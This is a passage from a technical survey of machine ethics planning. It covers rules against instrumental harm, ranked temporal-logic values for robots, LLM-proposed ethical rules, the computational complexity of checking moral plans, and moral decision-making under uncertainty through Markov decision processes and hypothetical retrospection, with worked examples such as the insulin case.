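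The test's result still depends on how the modeller divides up the facts. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, the researchers behind the smart home could not agree on how to make it evacuate people in a fire. They now lean towards treating electricity use, the harm in this case, as a separate consequence of having the lights on. It would then no longer be a means, because people could still see if we deleted it from the model. But splitting the facts this way could also excuse the push from the footbridge, which is the problem of closeness again.

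Another gap is that all the principles except the deontological one consider only the harms in the final state. Suppose a robot traps someone in a lift to keep them out of its way, finishes its work and lets them out. Being trapped is a harm and a means, but it is over by the end, so do-no-instrumental-harm does not forbid the plan. Lindner and colleagues leave the modeller to record such harms in the final state, for example by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

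### Values about the whole course of events

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, avoid this gap by letting values refer to every state that a plan passes through. They write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true in the next state |
| φ U ψ | ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true until then |
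| F φ | φ is true now or at some later point |
| G φ | φ is true now and at every later point |

For instance, the value G ¬trapped rules out trapping someone even for a moment. Grandi and colleagues give the example of a rule to close outside doors immediately after opening them in cold weather. We could write this rule as G((cold ∧ open) → X ¬open).

An agent faces a moral conflict if no plan, however long, satisfies all its values. The conflict may come from the starting state, from what the agent's actions can do, or from the values themselves, as when one requires a door to stay open and another requires someone to close it. Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` constraints cannot conflict with one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

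When values conflict, it seems reasonable for an agent to set aside as few as possible, but if it must either kill a human or leave a door open, each choice gives up one value, so counting does not help. Grandi and colleagues therefore rank values in levels. The agent compares two plans on the top level and consults the next level only if both plans satisfy the same values there. In another version, it compares how many values the plans satisfy at each level.

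The agent's own desires, such as completing a delivery, form one more level. Its rank depends on a number μ, which Grandi and colleagues call the degree of morality. With two levels of values, the desires rank below both when μ = 3, between them when μ = 2, and above both when μ = 1.

### The blood-delivery robot

In the worked example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Either action clears the way for the robot to move to its destination.

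| Value or desire | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: G ¬dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied only away from the theatre |
| Level 2: G ¬annoyed | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Desire: F destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Desire: F(destination ∧ ¬delayed) | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

The robot's choice depends on where it is and on μ:

| Degree of morality | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
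|---|---|---|
| μ = 3 | Ask | Ask |
| μ = 2 | Horn | Ask |
| μ = 1 | Horn | Horn |

Grandi and colleagues suggest μ = 2 for a robot making an urgent delivery to a patient in surgery. They would not allow μ = 1, because the robot would then put punctuality above safety.

It is odd to describe a robot as less moral when it hurries to help a patient. A modeller could avoid this by adding the value that patients in surgery should not have to wait for blood, and ranking it above the value of not annoying people. The robot would then sound the horn for a moral reason, and μ would not need to change.

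If someone is already annoyed when the robot arrives, no plan can satisfy the formula G ¬annoyed, so the value no longer counts against sounding the horn. Even with μ = 3, the robot would then sound the horn away from the theatre to save time. Weld and Etzioni's definition avoids this when several people are involved, because a constraint that already fails for one person still protects the others.

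These values describe what happens but not what causes it, so a value such as "nobody dies" cannot distinguish the bystander case from the footbridge case. To forbid only the push, the modeller would have to add a fact such as "the agent has used someone as a means", which would bring back the hand-written label that the deletion test was designed to replace.

Ranked values make choices easier to explain, because when one plan is better than another, the robot can name the values at the first level where the plans differ. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their language is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to some degree, such as keeping noise low. They had not implemented the model or tried it on a robot. The model also assumed a single agent that fully knows its environment and is the only thing that changes it. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and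 Parker, 2023) extended the model to several agents, so that the result of one agent's plan depends on what the others do. An agent can judge its plan optimistically, pessimistically or by the responsibility it expects to bear.

### Rules proposed by a language model

All these systems need someone to write down the values or rules for each situation. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) used a language model for part of that work. They argue that a broad principle such as beneficence requires different things in different settings. Beneficence may justify an unauthorised shortcut if a passenger in a driverless car urgently needs a doctor, but on a leisure trip the car should probably follow the usual traffic rules.

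Their prototype takes the user through four steps:

1. The user uploads a description of the planning problem in PDDL, a standard language for planners, and adds any assumptions and the principles that apply.
2. The language model proposes rules for that situation and explains each one. A rule names its good or bad features, such as dishonesty. The user can add, change or delete rules and rates the importance of each feature from 1 to 5.
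3. The language model translates the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL, and the user checks the code.
4. The software converts the code into costs for actions, and an ordinary planner, Fast Downward, looks for a plan. The user sees the result beside the plan that the same planner produces without the rules.

The prototype comes with example problems about driverless vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue. It does not test whether a harm is a means to an end, so it would treat harms that serve as means differently only if one of the rules required it.

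Zhong and colleagues report no user study and no test of whether the rules make the plans morally better. They cite two results for an earlier version, which had no user interface and used the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and the model successfully generated code 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional, and much stronger models have since appeared.

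Neither figure shows that the rules were good. Two rules can score as similar but differ in an important exception, and code can run without expressing what the rule means. The prototype relies on its user to catch such mistakes, but Zhong and colleagues accept that many of its intended users will not know PDDL. A nurse, for example, could correct a rule about patient privacy but be unable to tell whether the code follows it.

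## How much computation a moral verdict on a plan needs

To find out whether a plan does avoidable harm, a program may have to rerun it with every combination of actions left out. A plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra action doubles the work. The times below assume a computer that can run a million versions of the plan per second.

| Actions in the plan | Versions to run | Time |
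|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 million trillion | 37,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more actions in the same time. A shortcut that makes most of the reruns unnecessary would help more. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, gives reasons to doubt that a general shortcut exists.

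### Four classes of problem

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists usually treat a problem as tractable if such an algorithm exists. Four classes of yes-or-no question matter here:

- **P**: an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time.
- **NP**: whenever the answer is "yes", there is a proof of it that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A seating plan that keeps all enemies apart proves that such a plan is possible, however hard it was to find.
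- **co-NP**: whenever the answer is "no", there is a proof of that kind.
- **PSPACE**: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside both NP and co-NP, which lie inside PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

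Completeness results are proven, but the conclusion that a complete problem has no fast algorithm depends on a conjecture. The conjecture is P ≠ NP for NP-complete and co-NP-complete problems, and the weaker P ≠ PSPACE for PSPACE-complete problems. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones.

P ≠ NP was still unproved in late 2026, although AI had settled some related questions. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026, *Computational Complexity*). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Aaronson (2026, *Podcast about the Topic*) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). For a million variables, that is a number with about 100,000 digits, so the algorithm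 is far from polynomial. The results on moral plans do not rely on the exponential time hypothesis.

### Checking a given plan

In 2019, Lindner and colleagues classified the problem of checking a finished plan against each of their six principles.

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a plan | What the check has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Polynomial time | Each action, once |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | Every way of leaving out actions |
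| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | Every way of deleting a harmful effect |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | The same, plus four quick conditions |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | Every state the agent could have reached |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Every plan that might have avoided a harm |

A robot that rejects a plan for breaking the do-no-harm principle can prove the violation by naming one harm and one set of actions to leave out. Its user can easily check this proof by rerunning the plan without those actions and seeing that the harm disappears. No equally short proof is known for a plan that satisfies the principle, so a robot that approves a plan may be able to report only that it tried every combination of actions and found nothing wrong.

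The utilitarian and Asimovian principles require the program to consider everything else the agent could have done, as well as the plan itself. Even a proof that a better alternative exists may be very long. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion states, and the shortest route to a better outcome might pass through a large share of them. A program can search for such a route without storing all of it, so it needs little memory but may need a lot of time.

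Lindner and colleagues proved that a utilitarian check is as hard as planning. They took any planning problem and added two facts worth 1 each, with everything else worth 0. The agent can make the first fact true at any time, but can make the second true only after achieving the original goal. A plan that makes only the first fact true has a value of 1, so it is impermissible exactly when the agent could have reached 2, which is possible exactly when the original problem has a solution. A fast utilitarian checker would therefore be a fast way to tell whether any planning problem is solvable.

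The worst case for double effect is smaller than the table suggests. To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes that harm only from the actions that produce it. If three steps of a 40-step plan could injure the same bystander, the program has to run 2³ = 8 versions of the plan for that injury, rather than 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The number of versions grows with the number of steps that could produce the same harm, not with the plan's length. The do-no-harm test has no such limit, because leaving out any action can change the effects of later ones.

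### Turning a logic puzzle into a plan

To prove that do-no-harm checking is co-NP-complete, Lindner and colleagues translated 3SAT into a moral question about a plan. A 3SAT puzzle has variables, which can be true or false, and clauses, which each contain three conditions, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". A clause is satisfied if at least one of its conditions holds. The puzzle is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause.

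In the corresponding planning problem, all the variables start as false and a harm is already present. The plan has four parts:

1. For each variable, one action makes it true.
2. For each clause, one action marks the clause as satisfied if any of its three conditions holds.
3. One action achieves the goal, and also removes the harm if every clause is marked.
4. A final action brings the harm back.

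Carrying out the whole plan ends with the harm. To avoid that, we have to leave out the final action and make sure that the third part removes the harm. We set each variable by keeping or leaving out its action in the first part. The harm is therefore avoidable exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause, so the plan is impermissible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The published proof has a slip here, because the action in the third part produces the harm, but the argument needs it to remove the harm.

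Any fast method of checking do-no-harm for all plans could therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP. But the proof uses a very unusual plan, in which one harm depends on the combined effect of every earlier action, and a robot carrying laundry is unlikely to produce a plan like that.

### Finding a permissible plan

Finding a plan to check is a separate problem. Deciding whether any plan reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete in general, even when no moral principles constrain the plan.

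Finding a plan that is permissible under any one of the six principles is, in general, at least as hard as ordinary planning. If nothing in an ordinary planning problem is bad and only the goal facts have positive value, all six principles permit every plan that reaches the goal. A program that could always find a permissible plan could therefore solve any ordinary planning problem. Under the deontological principle, the problem is also no harder than ordinary planning, because the program can delete the bad actions and plan as usual.

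Grandi and colleagues found a similar contrast for plans judged by ranked values. Comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, because the program runs each plan once and checks which values the plan satisfies. It doesn't have to compute what would have happened without part of the plan.

Three other questions in their system are PSPACE-complete:

- Is there a moral conflict, meaning that no plan satisfies all the values?
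- Is a given set of values one that the agent can satisfy together, but to which it could not add any of the others?
- Is there a better plan within a given number of steps?

Grandi and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks for a better plan by comparing every possible plan with the current one. It holds only two plans in memory at a time but may take an enormous number of steps. They conclude that a robot often could not be sure of finding the best plan, and suggest looking for restrictions or approximations that would make the search easier. In terms of complexity classes, though, planning with these values is no harder than standard planning.

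The logic programs that preceded these planners also require a hard search. In the 1990s, Thomas Eiter, Georg Gottlob and Nicola Leone analysed abduction over stable models, the kind of reasoning that ACORDA uses to generate scenarios. Deciding whether some set of assumptions explains an observation is NP-complete if the observation has to hold in at least one of the resulting stable models. A program can quickly check a proposed set of assumptions and stable model.

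If the observation has to hold in every stable model, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains both NP and co-NP. The program must then find suitable assumptions and check that no stable model is a counterexample. ACORDA's filtering of irrelevant assumptions doesn't change this worst case.

### Measured running times

Benninger's 2018 experiments with crates, cats and trains show how moral tests add to a planner's computation in practice. One version of the planner tested for avoidable harm at every step of the search. Another tested only finished plans and kept searching whenever one failed. Each run had a limit of one hour. The table gives search times in seconds for runs without a heuristic (an estimate of the distance to the goal that guides the search).

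| Puzzle | Ordinary planner | Tests finished plans | Tests at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.216 | Over 3,600 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 851 | Over 3,600 |

Puzzle 4 is puzzle 3 with an unavoidable train crash added at the start. The permissible solution to each puzzle takes 22 moves, but testing finished plans took about 4,000 times as long in puzzle 4. In puzzle 3, the permissible solution ends without any harm, so there is nothing to test. In puzzle 4, the solution ends with the crash, and the program has to confirm that the crash would still have happened under all 2²² = 4,194,304 ways of keeping or leaving out moves.

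The program tested 4,674 finished plans in puzzle 4. It could usually reject a bad one almost immediately, because it first compared the plan with doing nothing. Approving the one permissible plan took much longer, as we would expect from the co-NP result.

Much of that computation was probably unnecessary. Moves made after the crash could not have prevented it and presumably could not undo it, so a better checker could keep them fixed and run only a few versions of the plan. Benninger suggested reducing the computation further by merging versions that end in the same state.

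The usual heuristic helped little, and in puzzle 4 it led the planner to generate even more plans that failed the test. It ignores harm, so it steers the search towards the short route that kills the cat. After the program rejects that plan, the heuristic still favours nearly identical ones, such as waiting one turn before killing the cat.

These times come from simplified puzzles in which the planner can miss some avoidable harm. Benninger wrote a more accurate version, but translating one small example into the planner's internal format then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07. For the harder puzzles, translation alone would have taken hours.

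An agent can also save time by reusing earlier decisions. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius compared three simple programs in a simulation with ten recurring situations, measuring time in computational steps. Each action had a fixed moral value between −40 and 40, which the program learned by trying the action.

- One program tried every action and then compared all the results each time the situation came up again.
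- Another repeated the first action it found with a good enough result. It was faster, but often settled for less than the best.
- A third tried every action once and saved the best one as a rule for that situation. It did as well as the program that compared everything, at one-twentieth of the cost.

The saved rules work because the ten situations never change. Stenseke and Balkenius note that trying every action is sensible only if none has a devastating result. A robot could meet that condition by testing actions in a simulator, or its designers could compute the rules before anyone uses it. Either way, the robot would have to recognise when a situation differs so much from the one a rule was made for that the rule no longer applies.

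### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) makes the most general argument about the computational limits of moral machines. It surveys complexity results for machines that predict consequences, follow rules or learn moral behaviour, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

Stenseke introduces the problem with a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but horrible together, so a customer has to consider combinations instead of just taking everything that tastes good. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take 34 years. Actions can interact in the same way, and their order may matter too.

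| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the best combination of *n* actions, given perfect predictions | Time grows as 2ⁿ |
| Find the best combination and order | Time grows as *n*! |
| Calculate exact probabilities in a network of causes | At least as hard as any problem in NP |
| Approximate those probabilities | Also at least that hard |
| Decide whether any given statement in first-order logic can be true | No algorithm can do this in every case |
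| Learn to predict well in every possible world | No learning method can do this |

The results for combinations of actions rest on the assumption that each combination could have any value, so a program that skips one might miss the best. They do not depend on P ≠ NP. Planning models usually have more structure, which a program can exploit. When there are few actions, checking every combination takes very little computation anyway. Four possible actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters.

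The two impossibility results in the table are also unconditional, though they cover far more than a moral agent needs. First-order logic can describe infinitely many objects, but the planning models by Lindner and colleagues have finitely many states, so an algorithm can always answer questions about them eventually.

The learning result has a similar limitation. Stenseke illustrates the result with a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences, and whatever method the program uses, it gets every day right in one of them and every day wrong in another. If all eight are equally likely, no method does better than any other. Real weather has patterns, and a program that learns them can do better. Stenseke accepts this but points out that a moral learner also needs assumptions about which cases are alike, and someone has to justify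 them.

The conclusion is therefore correct if "perfect" means finding the exact best answer to every problem in a practical amount of time. This doesn't mean machines will often fail on the problems they meet. Programs solve many large instances of NP-complete problems, and Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring. Nobody has measured how often hard cases arise among the plans of real robots. Puzzle 4 suggests they may be more common when some harm is unavoidable, which is also when a moral verdict matters most.

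Approximation might also reduce the computation needed. Stenseke replies that someone would have to decide how far from the best answer is morally acceptable. If the best outcome is worth 100 and the approximation reaches 50, we cannot use complexity theory to decide whether 50 is enough. Many problems are also hard to approximate. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson explains that, for many optimisation problems, this makes it NP-hard to improve even slightly on a standard approximation method. The result limits what general approximation methods can achieve, though it is not specifically about moral planning.

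Requiring only a permissible act instead of the best one does not remove the difficulty, since checking permissibility under the principle of double effect is still co-NP-complete.

For a yes-or-no verdict, approximating means accepting some errors, but designers can choose which kind. If a do-no-harm checker tests only some versions of a plan, every rejection is still correct, but it may approve a plan with avoidable harm. If it rejects every plan it cannot fully check in time, it will never approve a harmful one, but it will sometimes reject a harmless one. That caution suits a robot moving crates, but it could be disastrous for a robot deciding whether to evacuate a burning building, because rejecting every plan means leaving people inside.

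Humans have limited time and memory too, so the argument does not show that machines must be worse moral agents than people. In *Bounded Morality* (2026), Kanwal, Tran and Mineault treat all moral reasoning as approximation. In their model, an agent chooses how many people and relationships to represent separately (breadth) and how many steps ahead to look (depth). The computation needed to evaluate one course of action grows with breadth multiplied by depth, and each further course the agent considers adds to the total.

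An agent can reduce computation by grouping people together, but it must then treat everyone in a group alike. For example, when the trolley models use one variable for all five workers, they cannot represent a plan that saves only three. Kanwal and colleagues propose giving agents the same budget of time and computation, then comparing how much worse their choices are than those of an ideal agent with unlimited resources. By that standard, an imperfect machine could still do better than a person.

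Stenseke also concludes that a moral theory meant to guide decisions should set only problems that the agent following it can solve. Otherwise, when the agent causes harm, we may be unable to tell whether it acted wrongly or just lacked the resources to find the right answer. A utilitarian could reply that utilitarianism defines which act is best without telling anyone to calculate it. Stenseke acknowledges that an agent might produce more good by following simpler rules, and a robot's designers could adopt such rules for that reason.

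## Judging plans whose outcomes are uncertain, 2021 to 2025

In the planning models of Lindner and colleagues, every action has one known result, so a question such as "would this harm have happened anyway?" has a yes-or-no answer. It has no such answer when one of a robot's possible routes carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone and another carries a 1 in 20,000 chance.

Forbidding every plan that might break a moral rule would rule out almost all plans. An alternative is to forbid a plan only if the probability of a violation exceeds some limit. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) point out that the right limit is open to debate. If the limit rises with the benefit of the act, this approach starts to resemble utilitarianism.

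Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, gave another reason to treat uncertainty as a moral subject. Exposing someone to a danger may be wrong even if no harm results, and we miss this wrong if we judge each possible outcome as if it had been certain. Philosophers had mostly studied acts with known results and left acts with uncertain results to decision theory.

### Markov decision processes

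The standard model for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, and a reward R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for that step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough, because the agent doesn't know which states it will reach. It needs a policy π, a rule that says which action to take in each state and, in some versions, at each time. If the agent looks *H* steps ahead, the expected value of following π from state *s* at time *t* is

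V(*s*, *t*) = Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × [R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + V(*s*′, *t* + 1)],

where *a* is the action that π selects, the sum covers every possible next state, and V is zero at time *H*. The number *H* is called the horizon.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to a case from the philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour without insulin. Taking Carla's supply has four possible outcomes. Each death has a utility of −10.

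| Outcome of taking the insulin | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | −1.5 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | −1.5 |
| Both die | 0.1 | −20 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | | −5 |

We calculate the value of waiting by working backwards. If Hal is alive after one hour, waiting through the second is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6. Waiting both hours is therefore worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4, and Hal survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. He could also wait an hour and then take the insulin if he is still alive, which is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the insulin at once.

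### What one number leaves out

The usual objection to this method is that it puts every outcome on one scale. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an injury worth −10 and a death worth −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as a death. A larger penalty for death raises the number of injuries needed, but some number will still equal a death. This problem arises even when outcomes are certain. When they are uncertain, the method also treats a 10% chance of a death as being as bad as one certain injury.

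In Hansson's example, standard risk analysis treats a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die as equivalent to one certain death. He also observed that companies rarely argue after an accident that their policy had the best expected result. They usually admit they should have done more or blame someone else. This shows that the calculation is hard to defend in public after a disaster, but a utilitarian could reply that it was still correct.

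Hansson still accepted expected utility for some decisions. If 300 people a year are likely to die on a country's roads with compulsory seat belts and 400 without them, the expected figures are a good guide, because chance variations largely even out over many journeys. They are a weaker guide to a decision someone faces only once.

Abel and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards, as a framework for ethical decisions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) objects that earning the most reward does not make a policy moral. The moral content of Abel and colleagues' proposal comes from a "true ethical utility function", which somebody has to supply.

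### Doing the task within a moral limit

In 2021, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, proposed keeping morality out of the reward. Their system solves the problem

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) measures how well a policy performs the task and ρ is a moral principle that each policy either satisfies or fails. They gave two reasons for the separation. Small changes to a reward can change behaviour in unpredictable ways, and a combined reward requires the developer to convert moral considerations into units of task performance.

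They wrote simplified versions of three ethical theories and tested them on a simulated self-driving car.

| Theory | A policy is moral if | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | It never risks entering a forbidden state | Forbidden states include speeding, and driving at the speed limit among many pedestrians |
| Prima facie duties | The expected penalty for neglected duties stays within a tolerance | The duties are to drive carefully and smoothly |
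| Virtue ethics | Every action matches what a moral exemplar did in the same state | The exemplars drive cautiously, and some avoid highways and crowded places |

The car's reward depended on journey time, and following moral requirements made its journeys slower. Svegliato and colleagues call the resulting loss the "price of morality". Over three journeys, the loss was 21% to 28% when the car had to avoid both kinds of forbidden state in the table, and 7% to 19% under the loosest tolerance for neglected duties. It was 30% to 94% when the car copied the exemplars who avoided highways and crowds.

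Finding a policy remains fairly easy because each of these principles translates into linear constraints. The program calculates how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state. To forbid a state, for example, it sets the frequency of any action that might lead there to zero. Standard linear programming then finds the best policy. The program doesn't have to rerun the plan with parts left out, but it also doesn't determine whether a harm was a means to the goal.

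Seven experts in planning and robotics tried the method. They had to limit how often a car drove too fast for the number of pedestrians, once by changing the reward and once by defining duties. Every policy based on duties met the limit and was otherwise as fast as possible. Most policies based on rewards either broke the limit or were needlessly slow. Defining duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the reward. The sample was tiny, and the task suited the duty format, since the limit was an expected number of violations.

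A limit on the expected penalty also permits odd behaviour. With the loosest tolerance, the car sometimes chose at random between normal and high speed on its first road. The expected penalty stayed within the limit, although the penalty on a particular journey might exceed it.

A more serious difficulty is that there may be no policy that satisfies the principle. Suppose we forbid every state in which someone has died. Hal might die if he waits, and either of them might die if he takes the insulin, so the system has no policy to return. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider it, which is sensible during design but doesn't help Hal.

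*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps the same structure but expresses the limits in a richer language, deontic logic, which is the logic of obligation and permission. Its algorithm improves a policy step by step while staying within those limits. It reaches a local maximum, so a better permissible policy may exist.

### Looking back from each possible future

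Hansson's alternative, which he called hypothetical retrospection, was to imagine each way a decision might turn out and ask whether we could still defend it. The judgement must use our present values and information. If a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building and no fire ever breaks out, the owner has wasted the money but can still defend the decision, because a fire was possible at the time.

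Someone who declines a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, yet still have decided correctly on what they knew. Hansson therefore did not tell people to avoid regret. He advised looking for the futures in which each option would be hardest to defend, then choosing an option that is acceptable in all of them. If no option passes, we should choose the one whose worst case is least unacceptable.

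He also wanted plans to be judged partly by who bears a risk and who benefits. Taking the insulin cuts Hal's risk of death from 0.84 to 0.25 and raises Carla's from 0 to 0.25. Calculating an expected total offsets her loss against his gain as if they were one person. Hansson held that everyone has a right not to have others impose risks on them, though other considerations can override it. Drivers, for instance, are permitted to endanger one another because each benefits from a system that lets everyone drive, but Carla gets no comparable benefit from Hal's theft.

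Imagined hindsight uses only what we already know, so an obvious objection is that it adds nothing. Hansson replied that imagining an actual accident makes people think more seriously and concretely. That may be true of people, but a program doesn't become more serious by simulating hindsight, so a machine version of the method needs some other advantage.

### Turning hindsight into arguments

Kolker and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm in 2023. For each possible outcome of each action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable, given that it led to that outcome with that probability. It then compares arguments for different actions. An argument for action *A* defeats an argument for action *B* if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

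1. Did *B*'s outcome violate a moral principle that *A*'s outcome did not?
2. Was *B* more likely than *A* to violate that principle?

A utilitarian asks whether *A*'s outcome was better and whether *A* had the higher expected utility. The second question rules out criticism that relies on hindsight about luck. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the beauty product would have turned out better, but the company can reply that the research had better prospects. If the company makes the beauty product, it can't give that reply when someone argues that it could have saved lives.

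The program chooses an action with no defeated arguments if there is one. Otherwise, for each action, it adds up the probabilities of the outcomes in which the action's argument is defeated, then chooses the action with the lowest total. Unlike Hansson's fallback rule, this method ignores how bad a defeated outcome is. For example, a 1% chance of an indefensible massacre would count for less than a 2% chance of an indefensible broken promise.

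If utilitarianism is the only theory and all utilities are on one scale, the procedure always selects the action with the highest expected utility. No alternative can defeat that action, because the second question requires the alternative to have better prospects. Every other action has at least one outcome worse than a possible outcome of the best action, so the best action defeats it. The procedure can therefore select a different action only when it uses several theories or scales.

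Kolker and colleagues allow both. They sort utilities into classes, so that any benefit in a higher class outweighs every benefit in a lower one. This prevents many injuries from adding up to outweigh a death, but it also gives a higher-class benefit priority however unlikely it is. They acknowledge that an agent might then give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

One test case is a library system that could use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student the night before a test. The student passes with probability 0.54 if the system recommends the book and 0.30 if it doesn't. There is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

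| What counts | Recommend | Do not recommend | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | Expected utility 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| The same, and others finding out is worth −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| The same, but others finding out is worth −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Do not recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, and a separate rule forbids misusing data | Defeated in every outcome | Defeated with probability 0.70 | Do not recommend |

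In the last row, each option violates one of the two theories, and the program picks the option it can defend more often. It can also explain its choice as a dialogue, in which a critic names the principle that the other action would have respected, and the agent replies that the other action was more likely to break a different principle. Being able to give such explanations is a practical advantage for a machine, even where the choice is the same.

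### Planning with several moral theories

The 2023 program handled single choices and had to be given a list of outcomes. The 2025 planner works out the outcomes from a Markov decision process and compares whole policies. Users can rank the moral theories or leave some of them equal. A lower-ranked theory cannot count against a policy that is better according to a higher-ranked theory.

The planner first calculates how well each policy is expected to do under every theory. It discards a policy if another does at least as well under every theory and better under at least one. Suppose the theories are utilitarianism and a ban on any chance of theft. Waiting an hour before taking the insulin has a value of −8 and may still involve theft. Taking it at once has a value of −5, so it is better under the first theory and no worse under the second, and the planner discards waiting an hour. It then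 uses hypothetical retrospection to compare the two remaining policies, waiting throughout and taking the insulin at once.

Under utilitarianism, waiting is indefensible whenever Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84. Under the ban, taking the insulin is indefensible in every outcome, even if both people live. In this planner, a plan's non-acceptability is the total probability of its indefensible outcomes. The rankings lead to the following results.

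| Theories | Waiting | Taking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism only | 0.84 | 0 | Take |
| Utilitarianism and the ban, equal | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |
| Utilitarianism above the ban | 0.84 | 0 | Take |
| The ban above utilitarianism | 0 | 1 | Wait |

The published formula counts every argument that defeats an outcome, so taking would score 3 in the second row, because waiting has three possible outcomes. The worked example counts each defeated outcome only once, but both methods give the same verdict.

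The two theories have unequal influence here even though they are ranked equally. Taking the insulin always scores 1 because every outcome includes the theft, while waiting scores less than 1 if Hal has any chance of surviving. The planner would recommend waiting even if each death were worth −10,000. It therefore nearly always favors an absolute ban over a theory that tolerates some bad outcomes.

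### The larger insulin experiment

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every 10 minutes he goes without insulin. He has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on his way to Carla's house. Once he has taken her insulin, she has a 0.1 chance of dying in every 10 minutes. He can leave money for her. Separate theories represent the value of each person's life.

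| Theories | Choice | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's lives equal | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Hal's life first | Steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 | 44.7 |
| Both lives and a ban on theft, all equal | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal's life and a ban on theft without compensation, both above Carla's life | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

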